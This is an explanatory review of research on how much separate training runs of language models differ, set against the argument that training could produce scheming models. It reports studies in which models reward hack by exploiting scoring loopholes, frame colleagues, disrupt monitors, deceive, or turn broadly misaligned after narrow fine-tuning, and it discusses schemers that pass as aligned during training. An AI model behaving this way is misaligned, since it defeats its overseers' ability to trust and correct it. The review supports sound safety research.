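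The overlap fell when the autoencoder had more features and rose with longer training. It was also higher for an older design that penalises the features' total activity than for TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. Earlier studies had reported more than 90% overlap, but they used smaller autoencoders of the older design. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up a network's activity, but not a definitive list of what the network uses.

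Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the unmatched features are not simply noise. The individual features don't reappear when the seed changes, but together they occupy regions of the network's activity that do. Two autoencoders can cover the same region with different features, much as two maps can cover the same area with differently angled grids. They also found that each unmatched feature has little effect on its own.

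Comparing runs by their features can confuse differences between the models with differences between the autoencoders. Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on each of two language models that differ only in seed, and 40% of the features match. Two autoencoders trained on a single model may match no better, so the 40% figure alone would not show that the models differ. The researcher would first have to measure how well the features of autoencoders trained on the same model match.

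Differences between autoencoders also limit what they can show about scheming. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a complete list of features could show that a model will never lie. If a third of the features in one autoencoder are missing from eight others, failing to find a deception feature in a single autoencoder is weak evidence that the model has none.

### Shared concepts and different aims

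Even if every run formed exactly the same concepts, the resulting models could still have different goals. In the gold-coin example, a training saint and a schemer both have to recognise coins, and the schemer may need a better understanding of what its developers want than the saint has, so that it can pass for one. The two models could have identical representations of coins, developers and training, and differ only in how the rest of the network uses them.

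Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similar patterns of activity do not settle what the patterns represent. If a state usually responds to dogs but sometimes to a horse in poor light, correlation alone can't determine whether it represents a dog or a dog-or-horse-in-poor-light. On the theories they favour, the answer depends on how the rest of the system uses the state. They are arguing against the claim that converging models are discovering the structure of reality, but the point also applies to goals, which depend even more clearly on how a system uses its internal states.

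*Agent Embeddings* (2018), an early study of small networks that balance a pole on a moving cart, found a similar gap between representation and behaviour. The networks that balanced well chose quite different actions, yet their representations were more alike. One might push left, right, left, right while another did the opposite, and both kept the pole up. Because all the networks had the same task, the study shows that networks with similar representations can behave differently, but not that they can have different goals.

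Convergence could also make goals more alike. A network can hardly pursue something it can't represent, and an aim built from concepts it already has should be easier to learn. Huh and colleagues don't discuss goals, but their reasons for convergence suggest that broad training leaves networks with a fairly small, shared set of concepts. If so, most of the conceivable goals in the strict counting argument would be very hard for SGD to reach. A goal of making paperclips only on alternate Tuesdays fits the training data as well as any other schemer's goal, but few networks would already have a concept for it. In the odds given earlier, $N_S$ would still be enormous, but $w_S$ would be tiny because training would almost never produce most of those goals.

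But this would not necessarily make scheming unlikely. The goals that remain easy to learn would include simple long-term ones, such as making paperclips or increasing happiness, because any large language model has those concepts. They would include the developers' intended goal only if it is also simple in terms of the shared concepts. Convergence therefore weakens a counting argument that relies on the number of possible goals, but it has little effect on Carlsmith's hazy counting argument, which needs only a reasonable variety of ways for a model to become a schemer.

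Goals that fit the training data equally well are also likely to rest on closely related concepts, such as "gold coin" and "round gold thing". Models from two runs could share all the broad categories and still differ in which of these concepts their goals depend on. Evidence of shared broad categories is therefore stronger evidence that the models will all have some concept of gold coins than that they will all pursue coins.

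## Do larger models and pretraining make runs more alike?

Most of the networks researchers have compared across runs are tiny next to a modern language model. Huh and colleagues' reasons for convergence suggest that larger models should end up more alike. The direct test is to repeat *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. This produces a *base model*, which developers then turn into an assistant through *post-training*. But according to *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open language models, the developers trained only one copy of each model because using 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars.

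### Ten runs at each of five sizes

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the pretraining of the smaller Pythia models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. These 45 new models and the original Pythia models make ten runs per size. Every run used the Pile, a collection of English documents about 300 billion tokens long. The seed set the starting weights and shuffled the documents before they were packed into training passages, so each run saw different passages.

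Average scores on multiple-choice tests hardly depended on the seed. The models agreed much less about individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by luck, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

With four equally popular options, two models would match on 25% of questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means they match on 62.5%. On two sets of school-science questions, the new runs had a kappa of about 0.5 with the original run from step 10,000 until training ended at step 143,000. Kappa was higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect this early peak is an artefact, because all the models may begin with the same wrong default answer.

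Only two of the 50 runs had an accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were at the largest size (seeds 3 and 4), and in both the loss had suddenly jumped during training.

To see when the two runs went wrong, the researchers summarised the weights at each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and sorted the checkpoints into five states. The other eight runs at that size went through the states in order, but the two outliers skipped a state and later returned to an earlier one. They left the usual sequence long before their scores dropped, but this didn't give a useful early warning, because predicting a run's final performance took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

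Two failures in ten runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that size alone did not make every run turn out alike.

### How far apart are two runs' predictions?

A multiple-choice test records only the answer that a model prefers. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the models' full predictions instead. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Let $c$ be the text so far, and let $p_A(s\mid c)$ be the probability that model $A$ gives to token $s$. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between two models is

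$$D_c(A,B) = \sum_s p_A(s\mid c)\,\log\frac{p_A(s\mid c)}{p_B(s\mid c)}.$$

It is zero if the predictions are identical. Suppose the text so far is "It began to", and model A gives "rain" 80% and "snow" 20%, while model B gives them 60% and 40%. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is

$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits}.$$

Both models would choose "rain", so a test that scored only their first choices would find no difference.

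Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this divergence over pairs of runs and over many contexts. They used five of the PolyPythias seeds at each size, and 4,662 tokens of text from outside the training set. As training went on, disagreement between the runs changed in four phases:

1. Until about step 16, the models had barely learned anything. They gave every token roughly the same probability, so their predictions were close together.
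2. From step 16 to 256, they quickly became more alike. Each learned how common every token is and predicted from those frequencies, mostly ignoring the context.
3. From step 256 to about 2,000, they quickly moved apart as they began to use context.
4. After step 2,000, they slowly came back together. This phase began at about the time the models became better at using information from much earlier in a passage.

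The third phase is surprising because the loss fell throughout training, so the models' predictions were getting closer to real text while moving away from each other. This can happen because the models make the same errors at first. Once they start using context, each corrects some of its errors, but not necessarily the same ones.

In the fourth phase, larger models came back together faster, while the smallest stopped converging and finished about as far apart as they had been before training. The largest models had 410 million weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trend continues at a thousand times that size. One of the five seeds, seed 3, was an outlier among the largest models. It probably made them look less alike than they typically are, which would somewhat understate the effect of size.

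The last two phases seen in Pythia also appeared in the MultiBERTs, the BERT models pretrained from different seeds. The MultiBERTs had no checkpoints early enough to show the first two phases. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was still rising during the early phases and may have affected them.

The models converged again on only some kinds of text. By the end of training, they agreed well on common tokens and function words such as "the" and "of", and strongly where the next token was easy to predict. They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, their predictions were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning. Untrained models all predict nearly the same thing, so even a small disagreement after training could exceed the initial one.

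How large are these differences in practice? Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated divergences on 10,000 texts from the Pile. They measured them in bits per byte of text, where a byte is roughly one English letter:

| Comparison | Divergence, in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Pythia models of 410 million weights, different seeds | about 0.1 |
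| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits (median) | 0.44 |

Changing the seed had a smaller effect than rounding the weights, which developers routinely do to save memory. This comparison is approximate because the rows come from different sets of models. Kishino and colleagues also left out seeds 3 and 4 because their loss spiked. The 0.1 figure therefore describes two typical runs, while the full distribution of outcomes includes the failures.

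### The largest repeated runs

The largest published set of repeated runs appears to be in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). Madaan, Singh and colleagues pretrained ten models of 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that in much smaller models, changing the starting weights alone produced nearly the whole spread in loss, so fixing the data order may not have removed much variation.

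The ten models had very similar average scores:

| Test | Questions | Mean score, % | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 |
| GSM8k (school maths problems) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 |
| COPA (choosing a likely cause or effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 |

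The standard deviations are averages over 21 checkpoints. They are largest on the tests with the fewest questions, where one or two answers can shift the score by a point. As with the PolyPythias models, runs with similar average scores could still answer individual questions differently.

Later studies have used smaller models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion weights each, ten with different data orders and ten with different starting weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports on eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on several tests varied greatly, even when only the starting weights changed, though HellaSwag scores were fairly stable. HellaSwag is close to the pretraining task, since the model has to pick the text most likely to come next.

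*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared three models with 3 billion weights, each trained with a different random seed. They averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% across a range of tasks. Their scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, differed by up to 1.6 points. Both ranges are narrow, but they come from only three runs.

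Nobody has gone much further because the runs take so much computing time. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each of Madaan and colleagues' runs took about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Its own comparison used models of up to 1 billion weights, with three pretraining runs for each of 25 datasets.

These models are much smaller than the leading commercial models, though the exact gap is unknown because developers generally don't disclose model sizes. Madaan and colleagues' 2024 comparison included a public model with 236 billion weights, more than 30 times as many as the models in their repeated runs. Training runs have also grown longer. The open model OLMo 3 had been trained on 4.9 trillion tokens by one checkpoint, more than 20 times as many as each 7-billion-weight model.

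The gap in ability matters more for the question of scheming. The ten models averaged 25.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which random guessing would score 25%. Llama 3, an open model from 2024 with 70 billion weights, scored 78.7%. Carlsmith's argument is about models that know they are in training and plan around it. Models that solve 4% of school maths problems are very unlikely to do that, so these experiments can show how much seeds affect predictions and scores, but not whether different seeds would lead to different long-term plans.

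### Why copies of one base model stay close

Developers usually pretrain one base model and then train many variants of it. The variants start from the same weights, so any differences between them must come from what happens after pretraining.

Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues showed in 2020 that fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model generally end up in the same low-loss basin, according to *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025). Runs that start from random weights tend to end up in different basins because small early differences grow large. Pretraining takes the network past that sensitive stage, so the random order of the fine-tuning examples usually doesn't push it into another basin.

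Chang and colleagues found the same ordering in how models respond to harmful requests. Models post-trained from the same base model behaved much more alike than models from separate pretraining runs.

Kwok and colleagues tested when a small disturbance matters. They trained a network up to some step $t$ and made two copies. They then changed one copy slightly,

$$\theta_t' = \theta_t + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

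where $\varepsilon$ is random noise of a fixed size and $\sigma$ sets how much of it to add. Both copies then trained on the same examples in the same order, with all other randomness held fixed. Any difference at the end must have come from the change at step $t$. Finally, the researchers measured the height of the barrier between the two finished networks.

In small image classifiers, changing a single random starting weight, which had altered predictions in Jordan's experiment, also produced a large barrier. After only 0.5% of training, the same kinds of change produced much lower barriers. By halfway through training, only a very large change, around 10% of the scale of the starting weights, still produced a barrier. The researchers also tried reordering one network's neurons to match the other's, but the barriers remained. They take this as a sign that the networks had learned different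 functions, although a better matching method might have found a correspondence that theirs missed.

Networks were more stable when they were wider and shallower, or when their learning rate rose more slowly at the start. With both changes, disturbing the starting weights still produced some barrier.

Pretrained networks were far more stable than untrained ones, but how much more depended on the task. An image classifier pretrained on 100 categories of picture and fine-tuned on ten was more stable than one pretrained on ten and fine-tuned on 100. More pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps on several language tasks. On two of the tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. Versions of OLMo, a larger language model, could also become less stable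 with more pretraining when fine-tuned on maths problems.

The reason is unclear, but Kwok and colleagues speculate that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle when the task changes. This may also help explain why Juneja and colleagues found two basins among copies of BERT fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Sharing a base model makes runs more alike on average, but they may still generalise differently.

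### Checkpoints that generalise differently

If runs from one base model stay close to it, the choice of base model matters a lot. Even one pretraining run provides many possible starting points, because developers can stop it at any checkpoint.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined checkpoints from two families of open models, OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). Scores on ten ordinary datasets were stable from one checkpoint to the next. The researchers then gave the models tests in which a superficial pattern points to the wrong answer. In one, the prompt contains addition and subtraction problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by 68 − 60. A model that does the arithmetic answers 8, but one that follows the pattern gives the next number in the sequence.

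On this test, the larger OLMo 3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such swings *mode-hopping*. They found similar swings in tests of whether a model chooses true statements over ones that merely sound true, and whether it can identify a person from scattered biographical facts and then answer further questions about them.

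The swings also affected fine-tuning. *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as code with security flaws. Wen and colleagues gave different checkpoints the same fine-tuning on insecure code, then measured the probability they gave to misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The fine-tuning raised this probability for some checkpoints and lowered it slightly for others, and the effect changed sign several times over the course of pretraining.

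The negative effects were small, so some of them may be noise around zero. The stronger finding is that the size of the effect varied widely even though the fine-tuning data stayed the same.

Wen and colleagues found that one further training step hardly changed a model's answers, even with a high learning rate, so the swings were not just step-to-step noise. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. The researchers suspect that general methods and superficial shortcuts compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which prevails.

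To test this, they continued pretraining one 32-billion-weight checkpoint on three selections of data. Random data produced large swings. Data chosen to encourage either the shortcut or the general method made the model settle into the chosen behaviour. The experiment used only one test and one starting checkpoint, so it is preliminary evidence that the data control the swings.

If the explanation is right, the seed should matter too. The pretraining data were in random order, so a different seed would put different text just before the point where developers stop training. Two runs of the same recipe could then finish in different modes, even after the same number of training steps. Wen and colleagues compared checkpoints within single runs, so nobody has confirmed this prediction by repeating the pretraining.

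In these tests, the larger models used the general method more often and behaved more consistently across related datasets. But on some tests, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model followed the shortcut at nearly every checkpoint, while the 32-billion-weight model could use either method, so its checkpoints differed more. A larger model may therefore vary more on a task that a smaller model reliably gets wrong.

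### Common text and rare situations

The claim that larger models become more alike can mean either that runs agree more closely on ordinary text or that they agree in situations the training data barely cover.

Fehlauer and colleagues provide evidence for agreement on ordinary text, at least up to 410 million weights. The small differences between Madaan and colleagues' average scores are consistent with it too. But an average over ordinary text can hardly detect disagreement in rare situations. If $P(c)$ is the frequency of context $c$, the average divergence is

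$$\sum_c P(c)\,D_c(A,B).$$

A 10-bit disagreement between two models is very large. For example, one model could be almost certain of a token to which the other gives a probability of one in a thousand. But if the models disagreed this much in only one context per million, the disagreement would add just 0.00001 bits to the average, and they would look the same on ordinary text whether or not they agreed in that context.

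Training puts little pressure on models to agree in rare contexts, because it weights errors by how often their contexts appear. An error in a context that makes up a millionth of the data contributes a millionth of its size to the average loss. The PolyPythias models disagreed most on rare tokens, and Wen and colleagues' checkpoints disagreed on tests whose results ordinary benchmarks did not predict.

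Larger training sets should help with some of this. A word that is rare in 300 billion tokens may appear often enough in 5 trillion for every run to learn it well. But more text of the same kind helps much less with situations the data barely cover. One such situation would be a real opportunity for a model to gain power without its developers noticing, where, according to the counting argument, a schemer would behave differently from an honest model. Closer agreement on ordinary text would therefore be weak evidence that larger models share the same goals.

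## How much does alignment-relevant behaviour differ between runs of a language model?

Because ordinary test scores reveal little about rare situations, several research groups have compared runs directly on behaviour that matters for safety. They measured, for example, how often a model refuses harmful requests and whether it gives malicious answers to innocent questions. (A later section asks when such behaviour reveals a model's goals.)

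Chance affects an assistant through both the pretraining seed and the post-training seed. Most of the evidence concerns the post-training seed, because repeating post-training takes far less compute.

### Five rounds of harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much this depends on the seed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion separately on two collections of everyday questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing anything related to safety. They ran each of the four combinations with five seeds and gave the models 440 unsafe requests after each of five passes through the data. The harmfulness score was the share of requests that a model fulfilled, as judged by another model.

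Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in all four combinations, but the increase varied with the seed. Scores varied most for the Llama model after four passes through the Dolly dataset, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

Some of that gap probably comes from the answers rather than the training. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, any spread comes from training. The spread was sometimes much larger at a temperature of 0.7, which is closer to normal use, because the two kinds of randomness add up. If a model fulfils about 78% of 440 requests, random word choice gives its score a standard deviation of at most

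$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times 0.22}{440}} \approx 0.02.$$

The highest and lowest of five such scores would typically differ by about 0.05. Across 20 sets of five scores (four combinations, tested after each of five passes), the largest difference could reach 0.08. The observed difference of 0.09 is only slightly larger, so it is a poor estimate of the effect of the seed alone.

The seed could still change a study's conclusions. The Llama models were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher using one seed could have found the opposite. The content of the data had a larger effect. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, the harmfulness score stayed much lower.

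### Three seeds of GPT-4o

Fine-tuning on narrow bad data can cause a more dramatic change, the broadly harmful behaviour known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4o on code and on advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they made one set of correct answers and two sets of incorrect ones, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They trained three models with different seeds on each set and tested them on 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

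All the bad datasets produced misalignment, and the matching good ones did not. The bad-advice datasets had similar effects, all larger than that of insecure code, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. In this experiment, the data determined whether a model became misaligned, and the seed made too little difference to obscure that pattern.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen the malicious characters, because they make bad advice more likely. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a "toxic persona" feature whose activity separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. If they are right, the characters available to a model depend on pretraining, and which of them it adopts depends mostly on the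 fine-tuning data, so the post-training seed should have little effect.

### Twelve open models, two seeds each

GPT-4o may be unusually consistent between runs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code. They fine-tuned a second copy of each on secure code as a control, and repeated the experiment with a second seed. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect of the insecure code is the control's average score minus the insecure-code copy's, so a positive number means the insecure code made the model less aligned.

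| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (*p* < 0.001) | +4.42 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (*p* < 0.001) | +1.21 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (*p* = 0.051) | +2.06 (*p* < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (*p* = 0.205) | +2.29 (*p* = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (*p* = 0.192) | +1.00 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (*p* = 0.057) | −0.37 (*p* = 0.038) |

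The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two copies were equally aligned. With a threshold of 0.05, Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment on both seeds in the first two models and on one seed in the next three. They write that six models never showed the effect, but their main table lists seven. The extra one is Llama-3.1-8B, which showed no effect on the first seed and has no results for the second.

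A significant result on one seed and not on the other does not show that the seeds differ, because the two results may fall just either side of the threshold. The way to check is to compare the two effects with each other. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the *p*-values imply standard errors of about 1.06 and 0.89. The effects differ by 0.95, and the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{1.06^2+0.89^2}\approx 1.38.$$

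The gap is about 0.7 standard errors, so the two runs could easily have had the same true effect. For Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base, the paper doesn't give the second *p*-value exactly because it is too small. If the second measurement was about as precise as the first, the gaps are roughly 1.5 and 1.8 standard errors, which are also below the usual cut-off of about 2.

The clearest sign of a seed effect in the table is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein count as unaffected by training on insecure code. The training made the model slightly worse on one seed and slightly better on the other, a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. This is not conclusive, because with 11 models to compare, chance would produce at least one gap this large about 5% of the time.

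The seed may also affect when a model becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and found the last one that was not significantly worse than its control. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 of 40 on both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 on one seed and step 12 on the other. These steps depend on the same significance threshold, so they are noisy too.

How strongly the data push a model towards misalignment seems to matter more. When the researchers trained models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned. This suggests that the seed can make the most difference when the data push a model only part of the way.

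### Consistent cheating, inconsistent misalignment

Emergent misalignment can come from *reward hacking* as well as from harmful examples. A model reward hacks when it earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by making a program exit before the tests can fail. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to do this in its coding exercises also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Since Anthropic's models and training methods are private, a team at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reports the outcome.

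The team trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS by rewarding them for solving programming problems in an environment with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, but models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In another version, the team first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the loopholes, then trained each model with two seeds and no hints in the instructions. Both Olmo models learned to cheat with both seeds and neither GPT-OSS model did, so the outcome differed between model families but not between seeds.

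Misalignment was less predictable. These are the results for the four runs that learned to cheat from the documents:

| Run | Overall misalignment score | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The overall scores are close within each pair, but the two runs of the 7-billion-weight model differ by 26 points on the test of whether a model will frame a colleague. The scores on that test are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 trials each. If so, the 26-point gap is much larger than random variation in the answers would produce, but the other gaps in the last two columns could be due to chance.

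When the team combined the synthetic documents with the instructions, the order of the seeds reversed. The 7-billion-weight model framed a colleague in 44% of cases on seed 1 and 71% on seed 2. The seed that gives the worse model under one training recipe may therefore give the better one under another.

Most of the inconsistency that Golechha and colleagues emphasise is between models and between tests, and two seeds are little evidence of how much of it is chance. Their comparisons are also weaker because they chose most of the checkpoints by hand, just after cheating had peaked. The 7-billion-weight model became slightly more misaligned even in a control run without loopholes, so cheating may not explain all of its high score. The difference from Anthropic's result could come from the models or the training methods as easily as from the seed.

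### When equal scores hide different behaviour

The Olmo runs had similar overall scores but differed on individual tests, so a study that reports only one score per run could miss differences between seeds. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured how much information a single score can leave out. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 models, and tested these for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattering agreement with the user. The test questions were on topics other than that of the fine-tuning data.

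Models differ in how often they misbehave before fine-tuning, so the researchers measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse. If $r$ is the rate before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate after, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

A rise in deception from 60% to 70% gives a shift of 0.25, and a rise from 10% to 20% gives 0.11.

They also gave each model the standard test for emergent misalignment, which consists of eight open-ended questions and is scored by the share of misaligned answers. The score predicted the average shift across the eight behaviours well, but was worse at predicting which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. When they measured the same model twice on different samples of questions, the largest difference was typically only 0.07. Training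 on insecure code gave an average score of zero on the standard test across the eight models, but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each model and dataset, so the differences they found come from the models and the data as well as from chance. Even if two seeds produce the same rate of misaligned answers, the models may still misbehave in different ways, particularly in how often they deceive. In their study, deception accounted for 63% of the largest disagreements between models with equal scores.

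### Repeating pretraining as well

All the runs compared so far for a given model started from the same pretrained weights. Chang and colleagues repeated both pretraining and post-training. They used 75 base models of 1 billion weights, from three pretraining runs for each of 25 recipes that differed only in the pretraining text. They post-trained each base model twice on the same examples, some of which showed refusals of harmful requests, and changed the order of the examples between the two runs. This produced 150 models.

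Each model answered the same set of harmful requests 20 times, which gave a refusal rate for each request. Two models can refuse equally often overall but refuse different requests, and the correlation between their rates shows whether they tend to refuse the same ones. Suppose model A refuses three requests 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, and model B refuses them 80%, 40% and 0% of the time. B refuses less often, but the correlation is 1 because each of its rates is 10 points lower than A's. If model C's rates are 10%, 50% and 90%, it refuses as often as A on average, but the correlation between A and C is −1.

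Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, which makes even identical models look less alike than they are. The researchers corrected for this with a standard formula. If $r$ is the measured correlation between two models, and $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ measure how consistent each model's results are with its own results on a fresh sample, the corrected correlation is

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}}.$$

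A measured correlation of 0.90 between two models with reliabilities of 0.95 becomes about 0.95. The corrected averages were:

| What the two models have in common | Correlation of refusal rates |
|---|---|
| The same base model, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining text, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the same text nor the same pretraining run | 0.779 |

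Sharing a base model raised the correlation by 0.173, while sharing only the pretraining text raised it by 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. The gap between the first two rows also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and it hardly changed when the researchers used different safety examples in post-training. Two people labelled a sample of answers from four of the models by hand, and their labels showed a gap in the same direction.

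The value of 0.779 for unrelated models is high because all the models shared an architecture and the same post-training data. This high value is evidence that those two factors fix a good deal of the behaviour. With both held constant, repeating pretraining on the same text changed which requests a model refused nearly as much as pretraining on different text did.

How *often* a model refused depended more on the pretraining text. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall refusal rate, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the recipe's share is 12% to 70%.

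### The same seed on different hardware

Models that share a base model might be alike because they share a pretraining seed. If so, rerunning that seed should produce a model that refuses the same requests. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of the base models twice more on their own graphics processors, with the same seed, initial weights and data order.

Post-training did not restore the match between the original run and the two reruns. Models descended from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another after post-training, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a base model. Models from the two reruns had a correlation of only 0.851, even though the reruns used the same hardware. Hardware noise during pretraining was enough to remove most of the extra similarity over models from different seeds.

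The researchers also trained runs that shared only the starting weights or only the data order with another run, but neither detectably raised the correlation. This is consistent with Kwok and colleagues' finding that tiny changes early in training from scratch can lead networks to quite different solutions. A seed does not reliably determine what kind of model training produces, at least on ordinary hardware. Two copies of a base model are similar because they inherit the same trained weights.

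### What a fixed base model leaves out

A study that changes only the post-training seed samples just part of the outcome distribution. Let $Y$ be a measured behaviour, such as a refusal rate, and let $b$ be the base model that a pretraining run happens to produce. Under one recipe, the variance of $Y$ splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_b\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid b]\big) + \mathbb{E}_b\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid b)\big].$$

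Part of the variance due to chance is between base models, and the rest is between post-training runs from the same base model. For refusal rates, these parts are 32 and 19 points out of 51. Repeating only post-training would therefore capture about 37% of the variance due to chance, though this estimate is also imprecise.

The relative effects of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds may differ for other behaviours. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement on task predictions than changing the fine-tuning seed. They also cite a study of models that shared all but the last 1% of one pretraining run and still differed in their refusals after the same post-training. This resembles the swings between checkpoints that Wen and colleagues found.

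Evidence from outside safety also points to the base model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 *cognitive biases*, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. For example, a model showing the framing effect prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two rates are equivalent. The researchers scored each bias by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question and to a version designed to trigger the bias.

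The researchers used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each with its own set of instruction data for turning it into an assistant. The two resulting assistants sometimes had opposite biases. On one test of whether a model accepts arguments because their conclusions are believable, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50. The researchers then fine-tuned both base models on both sets of instruction data, using three seeds for each of the four combinations.

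Models with the same base model had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data didn't cause the biases. Biases varied a little more between seeds than factual knowledge did, but not enough to hide the pattern. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, that outside developers had fine-tuned.

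This experiment shows that the base model matters, but not whether chance in pretraining matters, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and training text. Separating chance from these differences requires repeated pretraining under one recipe, as Chang and colleagues did for refusals. The main experiments also adjusted the base model through a limited set of added weights, which may favour whatever the model had already learned in pretraining.

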